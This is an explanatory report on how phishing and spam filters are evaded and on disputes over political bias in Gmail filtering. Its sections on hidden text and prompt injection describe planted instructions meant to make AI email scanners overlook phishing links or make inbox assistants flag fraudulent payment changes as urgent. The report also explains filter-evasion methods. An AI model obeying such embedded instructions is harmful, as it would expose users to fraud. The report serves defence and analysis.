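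On whether the method works, they said, "It depends." Sublime's system caught both messages. It flagged the storage notice because of other signs, including brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. In the insurance message, it identified the story as irrelevant text meant to evade filters. In *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, from the trade publication IT Brew, Wescott said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen different cases in the week of the interview.

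This is weak evidence that the method fails, because vendors learn about salted messages mainly by catching them, and a message that deceived both the filter and the recipient would probably go unrecorded. It is also weak evidence that the method works, since spammers have often persisted with useless tricks. In 2004, for example, spam commonly included random dictionary words, even though they were already making it easier to catch.

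### Why language models can misjudge a message

Hidden text can influence a language model even though the model does not add up word weights. If a provider passes the whole source of an email to the model, the lure and the hidden story arrive as one sequence of text. The source also includes the instructions that hide the story, but the model has to infer from them what a mail program would display. Barracuda noted that models often process the source without distinguishing visible from invisible text, unless developers have trained or instructed them to ignore the invisible text. In Barracuda's example, a 20-word lure sits inside a 400-word story, so the recipient sees only about 5% of the words.

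Cisco Talos tested hidden text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using a phishing email that posed as a password notice from Outlook. Given the email's full source, the model described its intent as "neutral". After the researchers added a little hidden text, the model described it as "positive". In a second test, the model correctly described the message as a request for action, but after the hidden text was added, it described the message as an attempt to schedule a meeting.

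These were single tests on one email, with a small model that was asked about the email's tone rather than whether it was phishing. The company presented them as simple examples of what can happen when a provider uses language models carelessly. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of language models that detect phishing websites, found that text a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's source, can also enter the model's input.

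### Defences and their limits

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before any filter searches for words, a step called normalisation. This takes little effort and rejoins words that the characters had split. But removing the characters without recording their presence would waste evidence, because almost no ordinary mail contains tag characters.

Even this rule needed exceptions, because the first version of Microsoft's search kept flagging legitimate messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters. Other invisible characters have many more legitimate uses. Standard Persian spelling relies on the zero-width non-joiner, for example, so a filter that treated every invisible character as suspicious would penalise people for writing in Persian.

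Hidden HTML text is harder to remove cleanly because legitimate senders use it too. Marketers hide text in a message to supply the short preview that mail programs show after the subject line. Some senders include separate layouts for phones and computers and hide whichever does not fit. Cisco Talos acknowledged that its count of concealed content included such cases. The boundary between hidden and visible text is also unclear. The novel in Sublime's example was not quite the colour of its background, and a shop's pale grey small print may not be much easier to read.

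A provider can render the message instead of inferring its appearance from the display instructions. Microsoft's filters can take an image of the rendered message, extract the text, and analyse it. A large difference between the extracted text and the message's source is itself a warning sign. This method takes much more computing than counting words, and its accuracy depends on how closely the rendering matches the recipient's mail program. The Gmail trick relied on a peculiarity of how Gmail displays messages, which an image made with different software might not have reproduced.

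Bursztein advised combining several kinds of detection, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them with the same message. Two of the 2026 examples support this. Microsoft flagged nearly all of the loan offers, and Sublime flagged the fake storage notice, through signs that did not depend on the hidden characters or text. Attackers try to get past those checks too. The loan campaign relied on a marketing platform's reputation, and the gift-card campaign used hijacked legitimate websites, or lookalike domains whose mail passed the standard authentication checks.

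### What a reviewer sees

A person who opens one of the gift-card messages sees an urgent offer and correctly labels it phishing. But if the filter trains on the message's source, the label also counts against the words of the hidden story, as it did in the SpamBayes experiment. If the hidden text came from an Adidas newsletter, the filter would begin to treat phrases from Adidas's real newsletters as signs of phishing. This damage to a legitimate sender would be a side effect, whereas the Berkeley group's focused attack causes it on purpose.

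The retraining that Lowd and Meek recommended depends on this effect. They compared filters at a fixed overall rate of blocked legitimate mail, so their results could not show whether the filters blocked some legitimate senders more than others.

A provider can avoid the problem by training the filter on the displayed text, as the researchers who analyzed the 2.9 million phishing emails did, and recording the amount of hidden text as a separate feature. The reviewer and the filter would then judge the same message.

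Reviewers can also mislabel a message if their tools display too little of it. If a tool shows only the plain-text version, perhaps to stop images from loading, a reviewer would see the harmless boilerplate and could label a phishing message as ham. Someone investigating why a filter delivered a salted message needs to see the displayed version and the source side by side, with the hidden text marked, because the displayed version alone would not explain the mistake.

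Hidden text can also affect which messages people check. In the IT Brew article, Tom Gould of the consulting firm West Monroe recommended scoring messages by risk and sending the highly suspicious ones to human reviewers. Salting lowers the score, so a message that evades the filter may never reach a reviewer. Reports from recipients avoid this weakness because recipients respond to what they see. A provider could also send reviewers a sample of messages whose displayed text differs greatly from their source, whatever their scores.

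A golden set, the labelled messages used to test each new version of a filter, should include the hidden text and invisible characters in each message. If it stores only the visible text, a new version can pass the test and still fail on mail that contains them.

### Instructions written for AI systems

The newsletter and the novel gave a filter misleading evidence but contained no commands. Bertiger and Wescott classed them as "indirect prompt injection", though prompt injection more often means text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They report that such attempts make up less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime sees in mail.

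Some of these instructions are aimed at the security software. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, reported a campaign in June that sent fake document-sharing notices to steal passwords. A long blank space separated the notice from a passage below it, which imitated background information from a web browser and was phrased as if an AI system were describing its own work. Scholten and Filar, who work for Sublime, concluded that the passage was meant to make an AI scanner overlook the phishing link. Sublime's system flagged the message and treated the passage itself as a sign of an attack.

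Other hidden instructions address the recipient's AI assistant, and a filter's correct verdict may not help if the message is still delivered. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described harmful prompts inside harmless-looking emails. On 7 October 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported Barracuda's analysis of a campaign that combined a password-protected attachment for the human reader with hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The assistant might then describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

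In another Barracuda example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list changing the supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. Barracuda recommended removing hidden text before an assistant processes a message, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to supplier details. The approval protects the company only if that person checks the change with the supplier, because the attacker may have manipulated the summary.

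## Phishing templates tested against filters and rewritten by language models

Phishers can also get past a filter by rewriting the visible message until the filter accepts it. Most campaigns start from a template, the text and layout the sender reuses across thousands of messages, so one version that passes can be used many times. Language models now do the rewriting at almost no cost. Researchers and security companies disagree about how much this weakens filters, partly because they have tested different things.

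### Trying versions until one arrives

A phisher who wants to reach the users of one mail provider can open accounts there and use them as test inboxes:

1. The phisher writes several versions of a template and sends them to the test accounts.
2. Some versions reach the inbox and others go to the spam folder. The phisher keeps those that reached the inbox.
3. The phisher makes new versions of these and tests again, or sends the best one to the real targets before the filter learns to recognise it.

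A phisher who tests many versions of an email needs only one to pass the filter. If the filter blocked 95% of versions and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and at least one of 50 with a probability of 92%. The chances are not independent, because the versions usually share a sending server, a link and a request. If the filter blocks the first version because of its link, it will also block the others with the same link. Testing therefore works best against a filter that relies on wording.

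A phisher succeeds faster when each test reveals more. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the spammer learned only whether each message arrived, and needed tens of thousands of test messages to find the most helpful words. The search is much easier if the filter reveals its scores.

### Scores in Proofpoint's message headers

Proofpoint, a company that filters mail for organisations, included its filter's scores in message headers. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, outsiders could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter on them, and study the copy to write emails that would score well. The flaw affected Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019.

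A phisher can use a scored message as a training example, with the score as its label. Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. One message scores 72, and the same message with a single word replaced scores 66. If the filter adds up word weights, the phisher learns that this replacement takes six points off a score. The inbox test would not have shown the difference, because the filter blocked both versions. Once the phisher has a good copy of the filter, they can make millions of such comparisons without sending any mail, so the provider has no test traffic to detect.

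The filter's provider can fix this by removing or encrypting the scores before outsiders can read the headers. Copies of the filter that people have already trained stay useful until the provider retrains the filter enough to change its scores. Attackers can also still use the slower method that Graham-Cumming used in 2004, training a copy on records of which messages arrived.

*CVE-2019-20634* (2020), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. That is understandable, because the flaw reveals information but doesn't let anyone break in. The description mentions no campaign that used a copied filter.

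### Old mail in public collections

Academic researchers rarely have access to a provider's mail, so they train and test filters on public collections. Organisations seldom release private mail, and the same few collections have served for many years. Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, combined eleven of them:

| Source | Messages |
|---|---|
| TREC spam collections, 2005 to 2007 | 125,337 |
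| CEAS spam challenge, 2008 | 39,154 |
| Enron | 29,767 |
| SpamAssassin | 5,809 |
| Ling-Spam, a linguistics mailing list | 2,859 |
| **Subtotal, collections from 2008 or earlier** | **202,926 (89%)** |
| A general phishing collection | 18,650 |
| Two collections of advance-fee fraud | 4,832 |
| Nazario phishing collection | 1,565 |
| **Total** | **227,973** |

The paper gives 54,210 messages for TREC 2005, but its counts of phishing and legitimate mail add up to 55,210. Only the second figure is consistent with the stated total.

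Training a filter mostly on this mail gives it few examples of messages about services that appeared later. Bitcoin dates from 2009 and Microsoft Teams from 2017, so the older collections mention neither. The filter therefore lacks examples of both fake and real Teams invitations, which makes it more likely to let fake ones through and to block real ones.

The labels are also a poor fit, because Chiper and Ionescu count all the spam in the spam collections as phishing. The four collections named for phishing or fraud supply only 13,725 of the 108,032 messages labelled phishing, or 13%. One message they show as a correct detection is an offer to "Teach and Grow Rich", with a telephone number to call. A filter trained on such examples learns mainly to recognise advertising from twenty years ago.

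Chiper and Ionescu split the collection into training, validation and test messages, so most of their test mail is as old as their training mail. High accuracy on this test mail does not show how a filter would handle current mail.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) split the mail by year instead. They trained filters on phishing mail from 2005 to 2014 and Enron's internal mail from 1997 to mid-2001. They then tested the filters both on held-back mail from those periods and on phishing mail from 2015 to 2024 and Enron mail from 2001 and 2002. Among the filters that used the researchers' full text cleaning, a small neural network performed best. The error rates below are calculated from the network's published precision and recall.

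| | Mail from the training years | Later mail |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing missed | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | about 0.1% | about 5.5% |
| F1 score | 99.49% | 84.39% |

Most of the fall in the F1 score came from false positives rather than from a decade of new phishing methods. The filter missed about 310 of 4,491 later phishing messages and blocked about 1,240 of 22,458 legitimate ones. The legitimate messages came from Enron, like the training mail, and were at most about a year newer. Enron collapsed in late 2001, which must have changed what its employees wrote about. If a year of change within one company can cause this many false positives, the filter might do far worse on another organisation's mail today, but the study included no recent legitimate mail.

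All the legitimate mail came from Enron and none of the phishing did, so a filter could do well in both tests partly by learning what Enron's mail looked like.

### Misspelled words and adversarial training

Both studies also tested changes to individual letters. A phisher might write "l0cked" for "locked", which a reader understands but a filter that looks up whole words may not recognise. The recipient can see this change, unlike an invisible character used to split a word.

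Chiper and Ionescu trained three neural networks that process up to 1,500 characters of an email, one at a time. They used a program that swapped, replaced, deleted or inserted up to 10% of the characters in phishing messages to make the filter classify them as legitimate. The program had access only to the filter's classifications.

Their defence was adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered, correctly labelled messages to the training data. They altered 40% of the phishing messages in the training set and added the altered versions alongside the originals. Lowd and Meek had retrained their filters on padded spam for the same reason.

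| Filter | Unaltered test mail | Altered phishing mail | Altered phishing mail, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharGRU, the most accurate | 97.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.1% |

The attack did little damage even before the defence. After adversarial training, the filters were more accurate on altered mail than they had originally been on unaltered mail, which is suspicious. The researchers altered only phishing messages, so a filter could learn that scrambled spelling means phishing. Such a filter would be unfair to people who type carelessly or write in a second language. The published results do not show how the retrained filters handled legitimate mail with misspellings.

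The researchers show one false positive, in which the filter classified a legitimate message containing program code as phishing. They attribute the error to the message's many symbols, capitalised terms and irregular patterns.

They also compared CharGRU with Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, on 1,000 altered emails. On a laptop without a graphics processor, CharGRU classified 94.9% correctly in nine seconds, and Llama classified 76.8% correctly in about two hours. The comparison favours a filter trained for the job over a general model that saw a few examples in its instructions, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

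Kulal and colleagues tried to undo the changes before the filter read the message. Their software corrected spelling and separated words that the sender had run together. They ran several attack programs on about 500 phishing emails and, for each program, collected the altered messages that had fooled a filter. They then cleaned these messages and classified them again. The table gives the share of the cleaned messages that each filter caught for one of the programs, DeepWordBug.

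| Filter | After ordinary cleaning | After spelling correction and word splitting as well |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8% | 94.2% |
| Neural network | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 87.3% |
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 77.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The extra cleaning greatly improved most filters but made the support vector machine slightly worse. However, the attack program had tested its changes on the classifier alone, without the spelling correction. A phisher with test accounts at a real provider would test the whole system, including the spelling correction, and would keep the misspellings that survived it.

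The cleaning also lowered the best filter's F1 score on unaltered later mail from 86.64% to 84.39%. It improved nine of the study's 15 filters on this mail and worsened the other six. Spelling correction can remove real information by turning an unusual but correct name into a common word.

### Phishing mail reworded by a language model

Correcting misspelled words does not help a filter catch a phishing message that has none. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword phishing emails, then tested both versions on Gmail, Proofpoint, SpamAssassin and three classifiers they had trained themselves.

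The first test used 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones from the Nazario collection. GPT-4o could change only the subject and body, and had to keep the topic and the request for information. It followed written instructions for one set of rewrites, and for another it also saw three examples that the researchers had prepared. This table shows how many of the 600 phishing emails each filter missed.

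| Filter | Original | Reworded from instructions | Reworded with examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

These are the paper's counts of missed messages. Its columns of correct verdicts appear to be swapped, so its published detection rates are slightly wrong.

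After the phishing emails were reworded, the share that Gmail missed rose from 1.8% to 19.5%, and the share that the naive Bayes classifier missed rose from 5.5% to 30.3%. The original emails contained words such as "urgent" and "large payment", which the classifiers had learned to associate with phishing. The reworded emails used "confirmation", "membership" and "account update", which also appear in ordinary notices from banks and websites.

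The second test used 400 phishing emails about financial fraud. Gmail missed four of the originals and 51 of the versions that a language model reworded using examples. Proofpoint missed one original and 24 of those reworded versions. Using examples instead of instructions alone made little difference in this test, and Proofpoint did slightly better against the versions written with examples.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), a paper about a set of test emails, concludes from these results that "traditional filters fail against LLM-rephrased attacks" and that detection will increasingly depend on more advanced models. Yet the language models that Afane's group tested as detectors also lost accuracy. GPT-4o missed one of the original fraud emails and 35 of the 400 reworded ones, while Google's Gemini 1.5 missed 14 originals and 89 reworded ones. The best language model did better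 than Gmail, and the worst did much worse. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might both reword and detect better.

"Fail" is also too strong a word for filters that still caught about 80% or more of the reworded messages. But each message got only one attempt per method, and GPT-4o received no feedback from the filters. If a phisher tried ten versions, each with an independent 19.5% chance of passing Gmail's filter, at least one would pass 89% of the time.

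There are three reasons to think the experiment exaggerates the effect of rewording on commercial filters:

- The original emails came from a well-known public collection, so the filters' developers may already have used them. Rewording would then remove a match with known text as well as suspicious words.
- The researchers sent the messages to accounts set up for the test. Gmail and Proofpoint could not use the reputation of a phisher's own servers against them.
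- Gmail marked 27 of the 600 legitimate emails as spam, or 4.5%. Its users would not tolerate that rate in normal use, which suggests that the test mail looked unusual to the filter for reasons other than its wording.

The study also did not test whether people would still respond to the calmer messages. Afane and colleagues argue that a professional tone would make recipients less suspicious. But urgency may make some people click, so a phisher who removes it might lose victims.

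Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, selected 56 studies of phishing text written with language models, 18 of which dealt with defences. The review's scope helps explain why most academic evidence concerns wording, since it deliberately excludes how phishers register domains and deliver messages. Rewording does not change those parts of a campaign, so studies of phishing text cannot show how much a filter gains from examining them.

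Retraining also helped against reworded mail. Afane and colleagues built two versions of a 5,000-email training set that included phishing mail rewritten by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The three classifiers trained on them detected reworded phishing about 10% to 13% more accurately than those trained on traditional mail, and the support vector machine reached 94.4% accuracy. But the test contained only reworded phishing, so it did not measure whether the retrained classifiers had begun to block legitimate account updates.

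Kulal and colleagues also tested emails written from scratch by language models. Their neural network caught all 88 with the full text cleaning, while a nearest-neighbours filter using the same representation of words caught 47%. The researchers generated about 300 emails and discarded most as unconvincing, partly because the models' safeguards limited what they could generate. This test contained no legitimate mail either, so a filter that labelled every email as phishing would also have scored 100%.

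### What stays the same across a campaign

Security companies see whole campaigns, including the servers, links and accounts behind the messages. In September 2025, Microsoft described a campaign it had detected on 18 August. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a file-sharing notice. The attachment's name suggested a PDF, but it was an image file that could run code, which the attackers had disguised as data for a business dashboard.

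Microsoft thought a language model had probably written the code, based on an assessment by its own AI tool, Security Copilot, which pointed to long descriptive names, generic comments and needless complexity. The filter blocked the campaign for other reasons: the sender had addressed each message to its own address and hidden the real recipients, the attachment's type did not match its name, and the link led to a domain that Microsoft had already connected with phishing.

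Microsoft argues that AI leaves such signals largely unchanged. The case is only weak evidence for this, because the campaign was small and Microsoft, which sells the filter, learns mostly about the mail it catches. In addition, the language model's suspected contribution was to the attachment's code, so the case does not test whether better wording would have helped.

Cofense, another security vendor, found that 76% of the web addresses that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once across its customers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*. Yet 94% were on infrastructure that the company had seen before. Phishers therefore created new links much more readily than they found new places to host them.

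A blocklist of exact addresses would miss most of these links when they first appear, while a filter that checked the hosting behind them could recognise many more. The 94% figure is not a detection rate, because "previously observed" infrastructure may include large hosting services that honest customers also use, and a filter can't block all of those. Cofense collected these examples from company inboxes, which suggests that existing filters had let at least some of them through.

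Some signs of phishing come from comparing parts of a message. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) describes a system that gives GPT-4 both the header and the body of an email. The model flagged a message whose sender name imitated Blockchain.com with accented letters, while its address belonged to an unrelated domain. Rewording the body would not remove that mismatch.

Proofpoint argued the opposite in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each message came from a different real mailbox, concerned a different property and used different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one, the meeting link opened a genuine google.com address, which passed reputation checks, and then redirected the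 reader to an unrelated site.

In this campaign, the sender's reputation, the first link and the wording all looked normal. Proofpoint concludes that filters should examine what the sender wants the recipient to do. It sells a product that does this, but its article gives no figures for how often the product works. Still, the example shows that infrastructure signals can fail too. A filter can also compare conversations and detect that 30 strangers are asking one company's staff to join similar meetings.

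Attackers find some parts of a campaign easier to change than others:

| Part of the campaign | What the attacker must do to change it | Evidence from campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask a language model for another version | More than 30 different messages in Proofpoint's example |
| Link address | Generate a new one automatically | 76% appeared only once, according to Cofense |
| Hosting behind the link | Rent, register or hijack something new | 94% on infrastructure seen before, according to Cofense |
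| Sending account | Open or hijack another account, which may lack a good history | A hijacked business account in Microsoft's case |
| Final request | Choose a different fraud | The same request in every conversation Proofpoint described |

The experiments are strong evidence that rewording gets messages past filters that rely mostly on words, including simple classifiers trained on old public collections. They are much weaker evidence about large commercial filters, because they removed or distorted many of the signals those filters use. The vendors' cases show that these signals often catch a campaign whatever its wording, but the vendors chose the cases and did not publish how many campaigns they missed. A better experiment would send original and reworded messages through the same realistic servers, with the same realistic links, and also measure how much legitimate mail the filters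 blocked.

Rewording probably helps attackers most in conversational fraud. Cofense classed 18% of the malicious emails it identified in 2025 as conversational attacks, which typically have no link or attachment at first and ask for a reply or a routine business action. A filter that blocked every link on known infrastructure would miss these. If all the other malicious emails carried links, and 94% of those links were on known infrastructure, the filter would miss about 23% of all malicious emails.

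Even a few messages can cause large losses. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint, according to The Hacker News. If the criminal writes from a supplier's hijacked mailbox and asks for a plausible payment, the filter may have no bad link or unfamiliar sender to detect.

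## Political campaign mail: a test of whether filters are biased

Rewording and hidden text help attackers get harmful mail past filters. Filters also send mail that people asked for to the spam folder, and they may do this to some senders more often than others. US political campaigns have argued about this since 2020, because fundraising emails raise little money from the spam folder.

### Unequal errors

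A filter is biased against a group of senders or recipients if it makes errors at a higher rate on that group's mail than on other mail. For false positives, the rate for a group is

blocked legitimate messages of the group / all legitimate messages of the group

Intent plays no part in this definition, so a filter can be biased even if nobody at the company wanted it to be. It can also be very accurate overall, as in this invented example:

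| Legitimate mail | Messages | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the majority language | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% |
| In a minority language | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 69 | 0.69% |

The filter delivers more than 99% of legitimate mail, but it is 50 times as likely to block a legitimate message in the minority language as one in the majority language. A new version that blocked 9 legitimate majority-language messages and 55 minority-language ones would lower the overall share of legitimate mail blocked to 0.64%, but it would block more legitimate minority-language messages than the current filter does.

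Outsiders can rarely calculate these rates, because they don't know which messages the recipients wanted. They can count how much of a sender's mail lands in the spam folder, but that share can differ between senders without any bias. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of unwanted mail and 2% of wanted mail, whoever sent it:

| | Wanted messages | Unwanted messages | Sent to spam | Share in spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
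| Campaign A | 900 | 100 | 18 + 90 = 108 | 10.8% |
| Campaign B | 600 | 400 | 12 + 360 = 372 | 37.2% |

Campaign B might have bought a list of addresses, while Campaign A wrote only to people who had signed up. The filter's error rates are the same for both campaigns, but B loses more than three times as much mail.

### Three mail services in the 2020 election

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) at North Carolina State University measured the share of campaign emails sent to spam during the 2020 US election. They opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between 1 July and 30 November, the accounts received 318,108 political emails, about 20 per account per day.

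At each service, the researchers left 22 accounts untouched. Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mal to these accounts' spam folders. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican mail and 95.8% of Democratic mail to spam. At Yahoo, the share of Democratic mail sent to spam was 14.2 percentage points higher than the Republican share.

The accounts at each service gave similar results, so chance differences between accounts cannot explain the 59-point gap at Gmail. If Republican campaigns had simply sent mail that looked more like spam, all three services should have filtered it more heavily, but the gaps at Outlook and Yahoo were in the opposite direction. The services must have weighed the signals differently or learned from different users.

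At Gmail, the share of Republican campaign mail sent to spam rose as the election approached, while the Democratic share stayed below 15%. Each party's share also tended to be higher in weeks when its candidates sent more mail, but the correlation was about 0.45 for each party, which leaves about 80% of the weekly variation unexplained. At Yahoo, the Republican share tended to fall in weeks with more mail.

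### Comparing similar messages

The two parties' emails might differ in ways that affect a filter, such as length or the number of links. Ideally, both parties would have sent identical messages. Since the researchers couldn't arrange that, they used a statistical method called propensity score matching:

1. A model estimates the probability that a message came from the party whose mail the service blocked more often, given the message's measured properties.
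2. The method pairs each message from that party with a message from the other party that has nearly the same probability, and discards messages that have no close partner.
3. The researchers compare how much of each matched set went to spam.

They first matched on ten properties of form, including word count, readability, capitalised words, links and images. They then matched separately on words typical of six topic categories, such as fundraising and voter mobilisation.

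Most gaps in the matched sets were close to the original ones. At Gmail, the gap shrank in two topic categories but stayed above 40 points. It shrank because the matching discarded most of the Republican messages about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left", almost all of which Gmail had marked as spam. The matching discarded them because few Democratic messages covered those topics.

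Matching removes only the differences that the researchers measured, and they left out the sender's identity. Each party sent more than 80% of its mail through four marketing services, but only two of the four, Amazon SES and Mailgun, were the same for both parties. Iqbal and colleagues thought filters were unlikely to penalise such large services. But filters also judge a campaign's own domain, whether its mail passes authentication, and how many recipients complain about it.

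The researchers concluded that the sender's political affiliation appeared to play a role. In their data, filters treated similar-looking messages from the two parties differently, but any unmeasured difference between the parties could have caused this.

### What the accounts' feedback changed

The researchers used the remaining 12 accounts at each service to test how users' actions affected the filters. Four accounts read every message, four repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder, and four repeatedly moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Reading had almost no effect at any service. The other two actions changed Gmail's results considerably:

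| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Marked all inbox mail as spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Rescued all mail from spam | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Outlook hardly responded, even to accounts that moved everything out of the spam folder. Yahoo also responded little to this, but its gap almost disappeared for accounts that marked all their mail as spam.

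The figures are uncertain because each action was tested on only four accounts at each service, but the changes at Gmail are too large to dismiss. They suggest that Gmail treated political mail very unequally by default, and that a user could largely correct this by repeatedly moving messages out of the spam folder. Because few people would do so, Iqbal and colleagues argued that filters should be unbiased from the start.

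### Google's reply to the election regulator

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in April 2022. US law bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates. The committees argued that Google had made an illegal contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats by hiding Republican mail.

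According to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), Google objected that the study used only 34 Gmail addresses, when Gmail had 1.5 billion users, and that 27 of its 153 days came after the election. Google also argued that the two parties had not sent identical emails, and that the researchers had not examined authentication or how other users had flagged the same messages.

The objection about numbers is weak, because the untouched accounts agreed closely with each other. It matters more that these accounts were unusual, since they were new, had signed up for hundreds of campaigns across the country, and never opened a message. Google defines spam as mail the user does not want, and its filter had little evidence of what these users wanted. But they had asked for every message, so by a stricter definition of spam, everything in their spam folders was a false positive.

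The researchers accepted part of the criticism. The published version of their paper says they "cannot make inferences about the behaviors of the SFAs [spam filtering algorithms] in general". They could not control how many emails each campaign sent, how long it had been active or how many other users had reported its mail, or determine how much these factors mattered. They also said they had no reason to believe that the companies had created the gaps deliberately. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, repeated this after Republicans cited the study as proof of intent, according to MediaPost's *Study Authors Deny GOP Claims of Gmail Bias Again*.

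The FEC's *MUR #7991* records that in January 2023 the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe Google had broken the law. They found it credible that Google applied its filter neutrally and for commercial reasons. Under the FEC's precedents, a genuine commercial activity is not a contribution even if a candidate benefits from it, so the commissioners did not need to decide whether Gmail made more errors on Republican mail.

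### How honest reports can produce unequal filtering

Iqbal and colleagues raised the possibility that the filters had learned from voters who marked some campaigns' mail as spam. This could happen without an attacker or organised false reports.

Google's dashboard for senders shows a "spam rate", which Google defines as the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients manually mark as spam. Google tells bulk senders to keep it below 0.30%. If a share q of the people on a mailing list never wanted the mail, the sender's rate is

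(1 − q) · a + q · b

where a is the rate at which willing recipients report a message and b is the rate among unwilling ones. Suppose a is 0.05% and b is 5%. A campaign with 2% unwilling recipients has a spam rate of 0.15%, and one with 10% has a rate of 0.55%, well over the limit. If the filter then sends the second campaign's mail to spam for everyone, it also hides the mail from the 90% who wanted it.

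The same gap can arise even when two campaigns choose their recipients equally well. One party's supporters might click "report spam" when they are tired of a campaign, while the other's look for the unsubscribe link. A service's users might also mostly support one party and report the other's mail more often, which could explain why Gmail and Outlook leaned in opposite directions. Nobody can test this without the companies' records of who reported what.

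The gap can then persist because few people move mail out of the spam folder. It can also spread to candidates whose mail nobody reported, if that mail resembles the reported campaigns' mail.

A reviewer who checked the reports one by one would find nothing to correct, because each person who reported a message did not want it. To find the inequality, the provider would have to compare how often the filter hides each party's mail from people who do want it. The provider would then have to decide how far one person's complaint should affect another person's inbox, which is a question of policy as well as accuracy.

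### The lawsuit and a proposed law

The RNC sued Google in October 2022 (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC alleged that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. Google denied the allegation.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) also quotes the RNC's claims that its spam rate had been within Google's suggested limits and that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail. If true, these claims count against an explanation based only on complaints or volume. But a low spam rate is ambiguous, because people do not report messages that are already in the spam folder.

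No court tested the claims, because a federal judge in California dismissed the case, according to TechRadar's *Republican National Committee loses legal claim that Gmail marked fundraising emails*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges reasoned that Google provides filtering to its users, and the RNC was not one of them. They added that a legal duty towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering. They also refused to issue an order against future filtering, because the RNC said the problem had stopped.

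The ruling shows a difficulty for people harmed by a biased filter. The sender notices the loss but has no contract with the provider, while users have a contract but may never learn that the message existed.

In 2022, Republican senators proposed a different remedy. Their bill would have stopped providers from automatically marking political messages as spam and required quarterly reports on how much of each party's mail they filtered, according to Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*. Those figures could not have shown whether a filter was biased or a sender was careless.

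### The trade commission's letter and the WinRed links

The dispute revived in August 2025, when the New York Post reported that Gmail was marking messages with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. The story relied on a memo from Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. On 28 August, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google's parent company, Alphabet, that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). He cited the press coverage, public comments and the RNC's lawsuit, but offered no measurements of his own.

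Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*. The same rules can still produce different error rates for different senders, so this reply addresses intent but not the definition of bias used here.

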